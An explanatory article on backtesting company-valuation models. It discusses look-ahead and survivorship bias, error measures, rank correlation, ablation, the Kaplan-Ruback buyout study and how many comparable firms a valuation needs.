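# Backtesting valuation and forecasting models: rank correlation, ablation and small samples of comparable firms

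## How a forecast is checked against what happened

Backtesting is the practice of running a model on past cases, using only the information available at the time, and comparing its output with what followed. Banks backtest their risk models by counting the days on which the actual loss exceeded the limit the model gave, and international banking rules require large banks to keep that count. Meteorologists and oceanographers do much the same with weather and waves and call it hindcasting. The method also works on models that estimate what a company is worth or forecast which start-ups will succeed. But companies are few and unlike one another, and years can pass before anyone knows how an investment turned out, difficulties that weather forecasters rarely have.

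A valuation model can be judged on two separate things, how close its estimates are to the actual values and whether it ranks firms correctly from most to least valuable. The ranking alone is often enough for an investor picking ten firms out of a hundred, but a buyer about to sign a contract needs the amount.

### What a valuation model produces

A valuation model estimates a firm's value from facts such as its earnings, debts and expected growth. American accountants who do this work follow a standard from their professional institute, the AICPA. *Valuation of a Business, Business Ownership Interest, Security, or Intangible Asset* (2007) allows the estimate to be a single amount or a range, and lists three common approaches. The income approach projects the money a firm will bring in and discounts it to the present. For example, a firm that will pay its owner $110 in a year, and nothing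 after that, is worth $100 today to someone who requires a 10% return. The asset approach adds up what the firm owns and subtracts what it owes. The market approach starts from the prices of other firms.

The market approach usually uses a multiple, which is a firm's price or value divided by a measure such as earnings or sales. If similar firms trade at 15 times their yearly earnings, a firm that earns $10 million a year is valued at $150 million.

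Those similar firms are called comparable firms, or peers, and much of the result depends on which firms are chosen. The US tax authority, the IRS, gave guidance on valuing shares that have no reliable market price in *Revenue Ruling 59-60* (1959). It started with firms in the same or a similar line of business, then added conditions. A firm with bonds or preferred stock outstanding is not directly comparable to one with only common stock, and a shrinking firm is not comparable to a growing one. Each condition leaves fewer peers, but they are more alike. Researchers with large databases tend to choose peers more mechanically. In *Equity Valuation Using Multiples*, Liu, Nissim and Thomas (2002) used all firms from the same industry in the same year, except the firm being valued, and excluded an industry in any year when it had fewer than five firms.

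Nobody can look up the true value of a firm whose shares do not trade, but a valuation of it can still be checked because it is a forecast. The IRS described the valuation of securities as "in essence, a prophesy as to the future", and it defined fair market value as the price at which a willing buyer and a willing seller would trade, both reasonably well informed and neither under compulsion. A valuation therefore implies a view of what the firm will earn and what somebody would pay for it, and later events can contradict either.

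### The steps of a backtest

A backtest starts with a date, and a genuine forecast may use only information available by that date. Zhang and Stadie (2026) call this the as-of date in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, a study of how researchers test the forecasts of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). Valuers have the same rule. Under the AICPA standard, an analyst should generally consider only what existed or had happened by the valuation date, and a later event that was not "known or knowable" then does not change the valuation.

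Next the tester has to restrict the information to that date, which is hard because companies and data vendors revise their records. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer carry the original figures. A tester who used such a database to value Enron as of 2000 would be using accounts that no investor had seen at the time. The restriction also applies to the model's own settings, so a valuation dated 2000 cannot use an average multiple computed from prices between 1995 and 2005.

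The tester then runs the model for each firm, stores the output, and looks up the realised outcome against which the forecast will be scored. This may be a transaction price, a later return or the money an investment paid back, and the choice determines what the test measures. Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with stock prices from the same period and assumed that the market had priced the firms correctly. Such a test measures how well a model reproduces market prices, so a model can score very well even in a year when those prices are badly wrong. Cash paid back is a stricter standard, but it takes years to arrive and also depends on events that no one could have foreseen at the as-of date. Some outcomes will still be open on the day of scoring, as when a fund has yet to sell half its companies. Statisticians call these outcomes censored.

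The last step is to score the forecasts. A model may score well in a single year by luck, so the tester also has to consider how far to trust results from one date. Leonard Tashman, who set out the structure of such tests in 2000, distinguished fixed origins, where all forecasts start from one date, from rolling origins, where the tester moves the date forward and repeats the test.

A prospective test differs from a backtest only in that the forecaster records the predictions before the outcomes exist. Paleka and colleagues call this the "gold standard", because an outcome that has not happened cannot leak into the data. The outcomes may take months or years to arrive, and by then the model's makers may have replaced it. A backtest can cover twenty years of cases in an afternoon, so most of the evidence on valuation models comes from backtests. The tester has to keep two kinds of error out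 of them.

Look-ahead bias occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the forecast date. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), on AI systems that trade in financial markets, describes a common symptom: a model looks strong when the tester splits the data at random, so that later years help predict earlier ones, but much weaker when the split is chronological. Small leaks inflate results more than one might guess. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the true answer, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter. The forecaster therefore gets 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would have brought, however large the original error was. Zhang and Stadie derive this result for forecasts scored by squared error.

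Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from studying only the cases that lasted or that someone selected. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. Journalists write less about it afterwards, so a researcher who later builds test questions from the year's news will probably miss it. Yet someone could sensibly have asked a forecaster in 2024 to predict the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. Valuation data have the same bias. A file of firms that were sold or went public omits the ones that failed, so a backtest on that file misses the worst errors of a model that overvalues weak firms.

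### Valuation error

Valuation error is the gap between estimated and actual value, usually as a share of actual value:

error = (estimate − actual) / actual

An estimate of $120 million for a firm that sells for $100 million is an error of +20%. Liu and colleagues subtract the estimate from the price, which would make the same error −20%, so readers need to check the sign convention before comparing studies. Their results provide a rough benchmark for accuracy. When they valued firms by multiples of forecast earnings, about half the estimates fell within 15% of the stock price. However, their sample included only US firms with analyst coverage and excluded those with losses, so an error of 15% would be remarkably small for a young company without profits.

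The alternative is to take the logarithm of the ratio, ln(estimate / actual). Dittmann and Maug (2006), in *Valuation Biases, Error Measures, and the Conglomerate Discount*, show that this choice affects which valuation methods appear most accurate. An estimate of three times the actual value has a percentage error of +200%, while an estimate of a third of the actual value has an error of −67%. The logarithmic errors are +1.10 and −1.10. Percentage errors can't fall below −100% but have no upper limit, so they favour methods that produce low estimates. In the paper's sample of 52,112 yearly observations of US firms, a crude rule that set each firm's value equal to its book value, the net worth in its accounts, did as well as or better than methods based on comparable firms when measured by percentage error, even though the market typically priced these firms at nearly twice book value.

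Dittmann and Maug surveyed 14 earlier comparisons of valuation methods. Nine measured errors as percentages, five used logarithms, and none reported both. Dittmann and Maug prefer logarithms, but grant that the right measure depends on which errors hurt the person using the valuation. A bidder who fears overpaying, for example, might reasonably want overestimates to count more.

### Rank correlation

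To see how order differs from amount, take six invented firms. A model values them, and each later sells.

| Firm | Predicted value ($m) | Predicted rank | Sale price ($m) | Actual rank | d² | Error | Error if predictions double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1 | 500 | 2 | 1 | +20% | +140% |
| B | 500 | 2 | 625 | 1 | 1 | −20% | +60% |
| C | 400 | 3 | 400 | 3 | 0 | 0% | +100% |
| D | 300 | 4 | 250 | 4 | 0 | +20% | +140% |
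| E | 120 | 5 | 100 | 6 | 1 | +20% | +140% |
| F | 100 | 6 | 125 | 5 | 1 | −20% | +60% |

The commonest measure of agreement between two orderings is Spearman's ρ (rho), after the psychologist Charles Spearman. For each firm, d is the difference between its predicted and its actual rank. With n firms and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The sum of the squared differences, Σd², is 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. The constants set the scale so that ρ is −1 if the six firms finish in exactly the reverse order, where Σd² is 70, and zero if Σd² is 35, the average for random orders. When firms tie, each takes the average of the positions they share, and the tester computes an ordinary correlation on those ranks because the short formula no longer holds.

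Kendall's τ (tau) works on pairs. Six firms make 15 pairs, and for each pair one can ask whether the model put the right firm ahead. It went wrong on A and B and again on E and F, and got the other 13 right. The share of pairs correctly ordered, or pairwise accuracy, is 13/15, or 87%. Kendall's τ subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones before dividing:

τ = (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73

Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two carry the same information. Ordering each pair by coin toss would get about half the pairs right and give a τ near zero.

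Spearman's ρ carries slightly different information from τ because it squares the number of places between each firm's predicted and actual rank. One long fall therefore lowers ρ more than two short swaps do. Suppose that A had finished third, with B and C each moving up one place and the rest as predicted. The model would still have 13 of 15 pairs right and a τ of 0.73, but Σd² would rise to 6 and ρ would drop from 0.89 to 0.83. A ρ from one study is not comparable with a τ from another, since the two measures can give different values for the same result, as 0.89 and 0.73 do in the table. With only six firms, either figure may mean little, because chance alone can produce high values when the list is short.

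Doubling every prediction raises A to $1,200 million, B to $1,000 million and so on down to F at $200 million. The order does not change, so ρ is still 0.89, τ is still 0.73 and 13 of the 15 pairs are still in the right order. The average error, ignoring sign, rises from 17% to 107%. Buying all six firms, which sold for a total of $2,000 million, would have cost $2,020 million at the original valuations and $4,040 million at the doubled ones.

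The doubled model's error of 107% is larger than the error from valuing every company at one dollar, which Dittmann and Maug use as a deliberately absurd benchmark. The one-dollar rule is wrong by almost exactly 100% each time, and its ρ is undefined because six equal predictions can't be ranked.

Rank correlation measures whether higher predictions went with higher outcomes and ignores the distances between them. Mixing up A and B, which were $125 million apart, lowers ρ by the same amount as mixing up E and F, which were $25 million apart. Ignoring distances is useful when the whole market moves. If all share prices halve after the forecast date, valuation errors grow sharply for reasons that have little to do with the model, while ρ stays the same.

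Rank correlation can also be low when a model's valuations are accurate. If six firms sell for $100, $101, $102, $103, $104 and $105 million, a model could value each of them to within 3% and still rank them in exactly the reverse order, with a ρ of −1. That model would be useful to a buyer. A low rank correlation is therefore weak evidence against a model when the firms are nearly equal in value. A high rank correlation among firms of very different sizes may show little more than that the model can distinguish large companies from small ones.

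### Ablation

A score measures how well a model performed, but not how much each part of the model contributed. Testers usually find this out by ablation, in which they remove or neutralise one input or component, run the model again on the same cases, and measure how much the score changes. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the computer scientist Allen Newell named the technique in 1975 by analogy with similar studies in biology.

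*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes two uses for ablating a model's inputs. If performance drops sharply when an input is removed, the model needed that input. Ablation can also expose a model that relies on something it should not. In one image-recognition study, researchers masked the foreground of the pictures to confirm that the system was not guessing from the background. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the input may have been useless or another input may have carried the same information.

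The result also depends on which score the tester uses. Valuers often discount a private firm's value because its shares are hard to sell. If a model takes 25% off every firm's value and the tester removes that step, all the values rise by a third and the valuation errors change, but ρ stays the same because the firms' ranking does. ρ is also coarse when there are few firms. With six untied firms it can change only in steps of about 0.06, so an ablation that only swaps C and D in the model's ranking lowers ρ from 0.89 to 0.83.

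## Cash-flow valuations of 51 buyouts, 1983 to 1989

In a management buyout, a company's managers and outside investors buy its shares from the public, mostly with borrowed money. There was a wave of these deals in the United States in the 1980s, and they are useful for testing valuation methods. Managers who are buying have an interest in a low price, so federal rules required the company's board to say whether the price was fair to outside shareholders and to summarise any appraisal behind that opinion. The documents usually included some of management's cash flow forecasts, so for many companies both the forecasts and the price are public.

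In *The Valuation of Cash Flow Forecasts*, Kaplan and Ruback (1994) used these documents to test discounted cash flow (DCF), the usual form of the income approach. They started with 124 buyouts and 12 leveraged recapitalisations, deals in which a company takes on heavy debt but the public keeps some of its shares. Only 51 of the 136 had detailed enough forecasts for at least four years. Nearly half of the 51 dated from 1988. All 51 were completed, so the sample excludes deals that collapsed because a lender or buyer thought the price too high.

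### From forecasts to a value

The valuations use the cash available each year to everyone who financed the firm, lenders as well as shareholders. Kaplan and Ruback usually began with forecast net income. They added back depreciation, which lowers reported profit without using cash, and interest, which goes to the lenders. They subtracted spending on plant and equipment and any extra money tied up in inventory and customers' unpaid bills, and made smaller adjustments for deferred taxes and asset sales.

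For the discount rate they used the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), the standard textbook formula:

discount rate = Treasury bond yield + β × market risk premium

The market risk premium is the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of government bonds. Kaplan and Ruback used its average since 1926, about 7.4% a year. Beta (β) measures how strongly a firm's value moves with the stock market, and a beta of 1 means the two move one for one. Debt makes a firm's shares swing more than the business itself, so Kaplan and Ruback removed that effect from beta. They tried three versions: the firm's own beta, the average for its industry, and one market-wide figure for all firms.

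The forecasts covered only four to ten years, so Kaplan and Ruback assumed that cash flow would grow by 4% a year forever after the final forecast year. A cash flow that starts at C next year and grows forever at a constant rate g is worth C / (r − g), where r is the discount rate. Kaplan and Ruback also set depreciation equal to capital spending in the final year, because the forecasts on average put capital spending below depreciation, which can't continue indefinitely.

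Suppose a firm will produce $100 million a year for five years, after which its cash flow will grow 4% a year. At a discount rate of 16%, close to the typical rate in these deals, the first five years are worth $327 million today. Cash flow in year six is $104 million, so everything from then on is worth 104 / (0.16 − 0.04), or $867 million, at the end of year five and $413 million today. The firm's value is $740 million, and more than half of it comes from years that nobody forecast. If growth after year five is 2%, the value is $674 million, and if it is 6%, the value is $832 million.

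### Errors against the price

Kaplan and Ruback compared each estimate with the transaction value, which is the value of the firm's shares and debt at closing, plus fees and minus its cash. They also valued the firms using multiples of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). They took these multiples from three sources: listed companies in the same industry, similar deals priced within a year, and similar deals in the same industry. For the third source, they found no match for 13 of the 51 firms. They measured each error as the logarithm of the estimate divided by the transaction value, so a negative error means the estimate was too low.

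| Method | Median error | Standard deviation | Average error ignoring sign | Within 15% of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCF, firm's own beta | +6.0% | 27.2% | 20.0% | 49.0% |
| DCF, industry beta | +3.2% | 23.3% | 16.5% | 64.7% |
| DCF, market-wide beta | +1.0% | 22.5% | 16.7% | 60.8% |
| Comparable companies | −18.1% | 25.4% | 24.7% | 37.3% |
| Comparable transactions | +5.9% | 22.3% | 18.1% | 47.1% |
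| Comparable transactions, same industry (38 deals) | −0.1% | 28.7% | 20.5% | 57.9% |

The published version, Kaplan and Ruback (1995), summarises the DCF valuations as "within 10 percent on average" of the market values. That is correct, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in such an average, so one estimate 40% too high and another 40% too low would give an average error of zero. With the market-wide beta, the median error was only 1%, yet 20 of the 51 estimates missed the price by more than 15%. Lenders supplied a median of 88% of the money for these buyouts and the owners about 12%, so an average-sized error in the value of the firm was larger than the owners' stake.

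The comparable companies probably gave low values because buyers in these deals typically paid 40% or more above the previous share price, while the multiples came from ordinary trading. Comparable transactions did much better, and their errors had a similar spread to those of the best DCF version, but they were worse at distinguishing between deals. All the methods explained at least 95% of the variation in prices, mainly because big firms have big valuations and big prices. When Kaplan and Ruback removed the effect of size by dividing both estimate and price by EBITDA, DCF explained between 35% and 46% of the remaining variation and comparable transactions only 9%. This is unsurprising because a method that applies the going multiple to every deal of the period can get the general level of prices right without identifying which firms deserve a higher multiple. DCF and the multiples together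 explained almost half of the remaining variation, and Kaplan and Ruback recommend using both.

The small median errors also depend on the assumed risk premium and growth rate. With a risk premium of 5%, the three DCF versions overestimated prices by a median of 20% to 23%. With 6% growth after the forecast period, they overestimated by 11% to 17%. Kaplan and Ruback had assumed a premium of 7.4%, the historical average, which was the usual textbook choice, but the economist Olivier Blanchard argued at the time that the premium had fallen to 3% or 4% by the end of the 1980s. Kaplan and Ruback also calculated the premium that the prices implied, and the median was 7.55%. This is hardly separate evidence for their assumption, because if a premium of 7.4% gives a median error near zero, the premium that gives no error must be close to 7.4%.

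### Discount rates inferred from comparable firms

DCF was least accurate when Kaplan and Ruback used each firm's own beta, although that beta contains the most information about the firm. Hommel, Landier and Thesmar (2023), in *Corporate Valuation*, found a much larger version of the same problem among listed US companies between 2000 and 2019. They took analysts' earnings forecasts for three years, estimated how much of the earnings would reach shareholders, assumed growth in line with the economy after the third year, and compared the resulting values with share prices. They fitted the models on half of the firms and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. The test half had about 7,300 yearly observations on average.

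Hommel and colleagues prefer a discount rate derived from other firms' prices. Suppose a share costs $100 and is expected to pay $5 next year, with payments growing at 4% a year. Its implied cost of capital is the discount rate that makes the forecast payments worth exactly $100, which is 9% because 5 / (0.09 − 0.04) = 100. The researchers computed this rate for the firms in the first half, estimated how it varied with industry and size, and used the result to value firms in the second half as if their prices were unknown. If similar firms have a rate of 9%, a share expected to pay $3 next year with the same growth is worth $60.

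The average squared error, measured in logarithms, was 0.92 for the CAPM and 0.15 for discount rates inferred from firms of similar industry and size. The CAPM valuations were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.6, and the others by a factor of about 1.5. Using the average of the implied rates for every firm gave an error of 0.18. A four-factor model of expected returns did worse than the CAPM, with an error of 1.56.

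The formula C / (r − g) explains much of this. With growth at 4%, using a discount rate of 6% instead of the correct 9% multiplies the value by two and a half. Betas are noisy estimates, and their errors carry over into the discount rate. When Hommel and colleagues moved each CAPM rate halfway towards 10%, the squared error fell to about a third.

The comparison favours the implied rates in one respect, because they come from market prices, which are also the realised outcome. To check how much this mattered, Hommel and colleagues let the CAPM's risk premium adjust each year to fit prices, and its error was still 0.58. They also applied a single implied rate estimated five years earlier to current firms, and its error stayed at about 0.18. So the advantage does not come only from using recent prices. The implied rates' lead over ordinary earnings multiples is less secure, because it disappeared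 when the researchers replaced the analysts' forecasts with statistical ones, although the CAPM remained far behind both.

On the same scale, the squared errors in the buyout study were only 0.05 to 0.08, although Kaplan and Ruback used the CAPM. They had longer forecasts and valued whole firms instead of shares, which probably helped. The errors may also have been small because the people who agreed on the prices had seen the forecasts, and some had written them, which would make the small errors weaker evidence for the method.

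### Were the forecasts written to fit the price?

Dealmakers had reasons to adjust the forecasts in either direction. To borrow the money, they had to show lenders that the firm could make its debt payments, so they had reason to raise a weak forecast. They also needed an investment bank to call the price fair to the departing shareholders, and a lower forecast would make any given price look more generous. If they adjusted the forecasts to fit the price, a DCF valuation would be close to the price even if DCF were a poor method. Kaplan and Ruback take this possibility seriously and call it "hardwiring".

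They first calculated the discount rate that would result if the forecast cash only just covered the required payments to lenders and investors. For a typical mix of financing, that rate was 2.85 percentage points above the Treasury bond yield. The actual forecasts and prices implied a rate about 7 points above the Treasury yield, which rules out forecasts that barely covered the payments. Dealmakers could still have adjusted the forecasts to leave a comfortable margin.

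Kaplan and Ruback then compared the forecasts with actual results and found that EBITDA fell short by a median of 3.7% in the first full year after the deal and 14.4% in the second. A recession began in 1990, soon after most of the deals, and profit margins were only slightly lower than forecast. They therefore blame the recession more than deliberate optimism, which is plausible, though both could have contributed.

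Kaplan and Ruback also looked at deals where the pressure to adjust the forecasts would have been strongest. With the market-wide beta, 65% of the estimates were within 15% of the price in the more indebted half of the sample, against 56% in the other half. The share was 67% for the 24 deals with rival bidders or other outside pressure, against 56% for the remaining 27. Both differences are in the direction that hardwiring would produce. Neither is statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and the second difference amounts to about three deals. Another check used eight firms that returned to the stock market in 1991 and 1992 with much less debt, and the DCF estimates were within 15% for four of them.

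Kaplan and Ruback find no evidence of hardwiring but "cannot completely eliminate the possibility". They add that inventing forecasts was risky, since the same bankers and investors expected to meet again and creditors of a failed deal could sue. Even with honest forecasts, the comparison could be circular. If the buyers set the price by discounting these forecasts, anyone who repeats the calculation will get close to the price. Kaplan and Ruback doubt that this explains their results, and they note that dealmakers customarily priced buyouts as multiples of EBITDA.

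### Firms leaving bankruptcy

Bankruptcy gives the parties much stronger reasons to argue about value. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a firm can keep operating while it agrees a plan to settle its debts, often by giving creditors shares in the reorganised company. Suppose senior creditors are owed $100 million. If the plan values the firm at $100 million, they receive the whole firm, and junior creditors and shareholders get nothing. If the firm turns out to be worth $150 million, the senior creditors have gained $50 million at the expense of the others. Senior creditors therefore tend to want a low valuation, while junior creditors and shareholders tend to want a high one.

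Gilson, Hotchkiss and Ruback (2000), in *Valuation of Bankrupt Firms*, valued bankrupt firms from management's published cash flow projections and compared the estimates with the firms' market values. As in the buyouts, the estimates were generally unbiased, but individual estimates ranged from less than 20% of market value to more than 250%. Some of this error may arise because bankrupt firms are hard to value even for a neutral observer. But the errors also varied with measures of the claimholders' incentives to overstate or understate value, which suggests that distorted forecasts account for some of it.

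Later work on bankruptcy suggests that market prices can reduce valuation errors. *Do Market Prices Improve the Accuracy of Court Valuations in Chapter 11?* reports an average gap of more than 50% between the court's value for the new shares and their market value after the firm emerged from bankruptcy. The gap was 23% smaller where trades in the firm's defaulted bonds were public. Roe and Simkovic (2025) find that disputes over valuation in Chapter 11 have narrowed over the decades, and they attribute much of the increase in the speed of Chapter 11 cases to better valuation based on market prices.

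### Price or later results

All these comparisons measure a valuation against a price, so they cannot reveal errors that affect both. The firm's later earnings or repayments can reveal such errors, although they also depend on recessions, changes of management and luck.

Kaplan and Ruback also ran a rough test of the valuations against later defaults. By December 1993, 17 of the 51 firms had defaulted on their debt. The test counted a valuation as mistaken if it was above the price and the firm defaulted, or below the price and the firm did not. Valuations using the market-wide beta, which had the smallest median error of the three DCF versions, were mistaken in 65% of cases, the most of any method. Those using the firm's own beta were mistaken in 45%. Approving every deal would have been a mistake in 17 of the 51 cases, or 33%, a lower rate than that of any method that covered the whole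 sample.

This is weak evidence against DCF, because default is a crude measure of failure and the recession affected many firms at once. The test also counts only whether an estimate was above or below the price, which means very little when the two are within 1% or 2% of each other. Still, the 51 deals provide no evidence that DCF could separate good buyouts from bad ones, however well it reproduced their prices.

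For listed firms, later share returns are a more sensitive outcome to test against. When a model values a share above its price, a test against price counts the gap as an error, while a test against returns treats it as a forecast that the share will do better than others. A model that matched every price exactly would get a perfect score against price but would not predict which shares will do better.

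Bartram and Grinblatt (2017), in *Agnostic Fundamental Analysis Works*, ran the second kind of test on US shares over 310 months, from March 1987 to December 2012. Each month they fitted a single formula relating all the firms' market values to 28 items from their accounts, such as assets and income, and used its output for each firm as the estimated fair value. To avoid look-ahead bias, they used a database that preserves the accounts as investors knew them at the time. They ranked the shares by the gap between estimated value and price, divided them into five equal groups, and recorded the next month's returns.

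Many of the estimates were absurd as valuations. The estimated value averaged 538% above the price in the group that looked most underpriced and 203% below it in the group that looked most overpriced. The second figure is possible only because the formula gave some firms negative values. Bartram and Grinblatt knew that the method was crude and relied on the ranking. The most underpriced group earned 0.42 percentage points a month more than the most overpriced, or about 5% a year, and did better in 58% of the months. After adjusting for risk, the difference was between 4% and 10% a year. The forecast was almost useless for a single share, since the average correlation between the gap from estimated value to price and the next month's return was 0.005. The effect was visible only across thousands of shares and hundreds of months.

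Investors may demand a higher return for bearing some risk that the adjustments missed, so a higher return does not prove that the shares were underpriced. Bartram and Grinblatt answer that such a risk would probably change slowly, so an old ranking should predict returns about as well as a new one. But under one of their risk adjustments, the monthly difference in returns fell from 0.73 to 0.46 percentage points when the ranking was a month out of date, and it disappeared over 34 months. This pattern is consistent with prices moving back towards fair value. Hou, Mo and colleagues (2020) favour another explanation in *Security Analysis*, reporting that a model of normal returns based on firms' investment, profitability and expected growth explains much of the result.

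The method's predictive power has held up in other tests. Bartram and Grinblatt, in *Global Market Inefficiencies*, extended the method to more than 25,000 shares in 36 countries and found significant risk-adjusted returns in most regions. Long and Li (2025), in *Agnostic Fundamental Analysis via Machine Learning*, replaced the simple formula with decision trees and neural networks, whose estimates predicted returns better than the linear versions, particularly for small firms and in volatile periods.

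## How many comparable firms a valuation needs

Valuers often have few comparable firms to choose from. Kaplan and Ruback found no recent deal in the same industry for 13 of their 51 buyouts. Even where listed companies are plentiful, brokers usually value a share from only four to six peers, while academics tend to use every firm in the industry. *Optimal Equity Valuation Using Multiples* (Cooper and Lambertides, 2023) compares the accuracy of the two practices.

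The peculiarities of individual firms average out in a large group of comparable firms, but with a small group the valuer can use only those most like the target (the firm being valued).

### Ten peers or the whole industry

Cooper and Lambertides used a database of analysts' forecasts for 1982 to 2014. They left out firms with losses, shares priced under $2, the most extreme multiples, and any industry with fewer than 21 firms in a given year. This left 23,614 valuations across 625 combinations of industry and year, so a whole industry had about 38 firms on average.

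For each target firm, Cooper and Lambertides ranked the other firms in its industry by how close their forecast long-term growth was to the target's. Growth is sensible to match on because investors pay more for a dollar of earnings if they expect earnings to rise. Cooper and Lambertides then valued the target from the two closest firms, the five closest and so on up to the whole industry, and compared each estimate with the target's share price.

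They combined the peers' price-earnings multiples using the harmonic mean, which Liu and colleagues had found more accurate than the ordinary mean or the median. The harmonic mean is the inverse of the average earnings-price ratio, so a single very high multiple has less influence on it. If one peer trades at 10 times earnings and another at 30 times, the ordinary mean is 20 and the harmonic mean is 15.

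| Number of peers | Average error ignoring sign | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.5% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 24.6% | 33.8% |
| 50 | 25.2% | 34.2% |
| Whole industry | 26.0% | 35.1% |

Ten peers did slightly better than the whole industry and five slightly worse. The figures for 50 peers are not strictly comparable with the others, since only 139 of the 625 combinations had enough firms. Small groups did worse mainly because of occasional very large errors. Errors above 200% occurred 185 times with two peers, 60 with five, 30 with ten and 16 with the whole industry. Someone more worried about very large errors than ordinary ones therefore has a reason to prefer a larger group, even though the average error is about the same.

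The way Cooper and Lambertides broke ties may make the small groups look more accurate than they are. They preferred the firm whose price-earnings multiple was closer to the target's when two firms had the same growth forecast. The target's multiple depends on its share price, which the valuation is supposed to estimate. Such ties are probably common because analysts tend to forecast growth in round numbers. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a similar leak of price information by leaving the target in its own peer group, which narrowed the range containing the middle half of the errors from 31.7 percentage points to 30.1. The leak in Cooper and Lambertides's later study was probably not very large either, or the valuations from two peers would have been more accurate.

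The valuation error depended much more on the year and the industry than on the number of peers. With ten peers, the average error was 17% in 1985 and 38% in 1999, at the height of the internet boom. It was 12% for electric utilities and 35% for one group of leisure companies. Cooper and Lambertides looked for industry characteristics that would predict whether a small group of peers works well, but found little of use except that larger groups worked relatively better in larger industries.

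They conclude that about five peers are best when the peers' average growth forecast is within one percentage point of the target's, as it was in 80% of cases. But in those cases the average error was lowest with ten peers, at 24.8%, compared with 26.3% with five and 25.6% with the whole industry.

### The choice of measure and of peers

A valuer also has to choose which measure of a firm to multiply by its peers' multiple. Liu and colleagues tested 17 measures on 19,879 yearly observations of US firms from 1982 to 1999. For each firm, they multiplied the measure by the harmonic mean of its industry peers' multiples and calculated the estimate's percentage error against the share price. They compared the measures by the width of the range containing the middle half of the errors, which a few extreme errors can't distort.

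| Measure | Width of the middle half of errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Forecast earnings, two years ahead | 31.7 |
| Forecast earnings, one year ahead | 34.8 |
| Past earnings without one-off items | 44.2 |
| EBITDA | 55.3 |
| Book value | 60.2 |
| Sales | 73.8 |
| Cash flow from operations | 77.7 |

Almost 60% of the estimates based on earnings forecasts for two years ahead were within 20% of the share price. Estimates based on the sum of the next five years' forecasts were slightly more accurate. The article's abstract ranks sales last, although cash flow from operations did a little worse. The order varied little between industries, contrary to the popular view that each industry has its own best multiple. Among six representative measures, the two-year forecast came first in 66 of 81 industries, and sales never came first or second.

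Three models that added discounted future profits to book value were more elaborate than the simple multiples of forecast earnings but did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions about profits in the distant future, which also had a large effect on the buyout valuations. When they relaxed their requirement that earnings and cash flow be positive, the sample more than doubled and the width for the two-year forecast rose from 31.7 to 39.6 points.

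Each of these tests used a single measure, and an ablation of a model that combined several could give quite a different answer. The earnings forecasts had correlations of about 0.9 with one another, so a model that included them all would probably lose little accuracy without the two-year forecast, even though that forecast was among the best on its own. A measure that does badly alone can also improve a model by correcting the errors of another. When Liu and colleagues combined two or more measures, accuracy improved only slightly over forecast earnings alone. This suggests that the forecasts already contained most of the useful information, and that removing book value or sales from a combined model would reduce accuracy only slightly.

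In 1992 the accounting researcher Andrew Alford tested ways of selecting peers for valuing firms with price-earnings multiples. The US government's standard industry codes have up to four digits, and each further digit denotes a narrower industry. Liu and colleagues report that Alford's valuation errors fell when he matched firms on two digits instead of one, and again with three, but did not fall further with a fourth. He also tried selecting peers by size, debt, expected growth and return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital. According to Cooper and Lambertides, none of these did better than using every firm with the same three-digit code. Expected growth was the most useful of them, but it added little or nothing once the peers came from the same industry.

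Selecting peers too broadly makes valuations less precise. When Liu and colleagues used every firm in the market as a peer instead of only those in the target's industry, the width for the two-year forecast rose from 31.7 to 38.8 points, although each valuation drew on far more firms.

### Why extra peers help so little

A simple model accounts for most of these results. Suppose that the logarithms of the multiples in an industry vary around a common mean with standard deviation σ, and that each firm's deviation is independent of the others. The valuer estimates the target's multiple by averaging those of k peers. The peers' average differs from the true mean by chance, with variance σ²/k. The target's own multiple also differs from the mean, with variance σ². The two deviations are independent, so their variances add up:

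standard deviation of the error = √(σ² + σ²/k) = σ√(1 + 1/k)

The error is 1.41σ with one peer, 1.10σ with five, 1.05σ with ten and 1.005σ with a hundred. Going from one peer to ten cuts it by about 26%, but going from ten to a hundred cuts it by only about 4%. Even an unlimited number of peers leaves an error of σ, because averaging other firms' multiples doesn't account for how the target differs from those firms. To reduce σ, the valuer needs peers that resemble the target more closely or a measure whose multiples vary less. This is why switching from sales to forecast earnings improved accuracy much more than adding peers did.

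The formula fits Cooper and Lambertides' results well for two to ten peers. Starting from their average error of 24.6% with 20 peers, it predicts an error of 29.4% with two peers (the actual error was 30.5%), 26.3% with five (actual 26.5%) and 25.2% with ten (actual 25.1%). For the whole industry it predicts about 24.3%, but the actual error was 26.0%.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the formula treats the hundredth peer as no less similar to the target than the first. In practice a valuer who wants more peers has to accept looser matches, and their average multiple may be systematically too high or too low for this target. If b is this bias, measured in logarithms, then

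mean squared error = σ²(1 + 1/k) + b²

Going from 10 peers to 100 lowers the first term from 1.10σ² to 1.01σ². A bias of 0.3σ adds 0.09σ², which cancels the gain. If σ is 0.30, that bias is only about 9% of the firm's value.

Cooper and Lambertides' results include an example of almost exactly this size. In a fifth of their valuations, the five closest peers differed noticeably from the target in expected growth. For these valuations, estimates from the five peers were 1% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 41.0%. Estimates from the whole industry were 9% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 35.6%, so the larger group had more bias and less variance. The average absolute error was nearly the same, at 27.5% with five peers and 27.7% with the whole industry, but the whole industry had a lower squared error because it produced fewer extreme misses.

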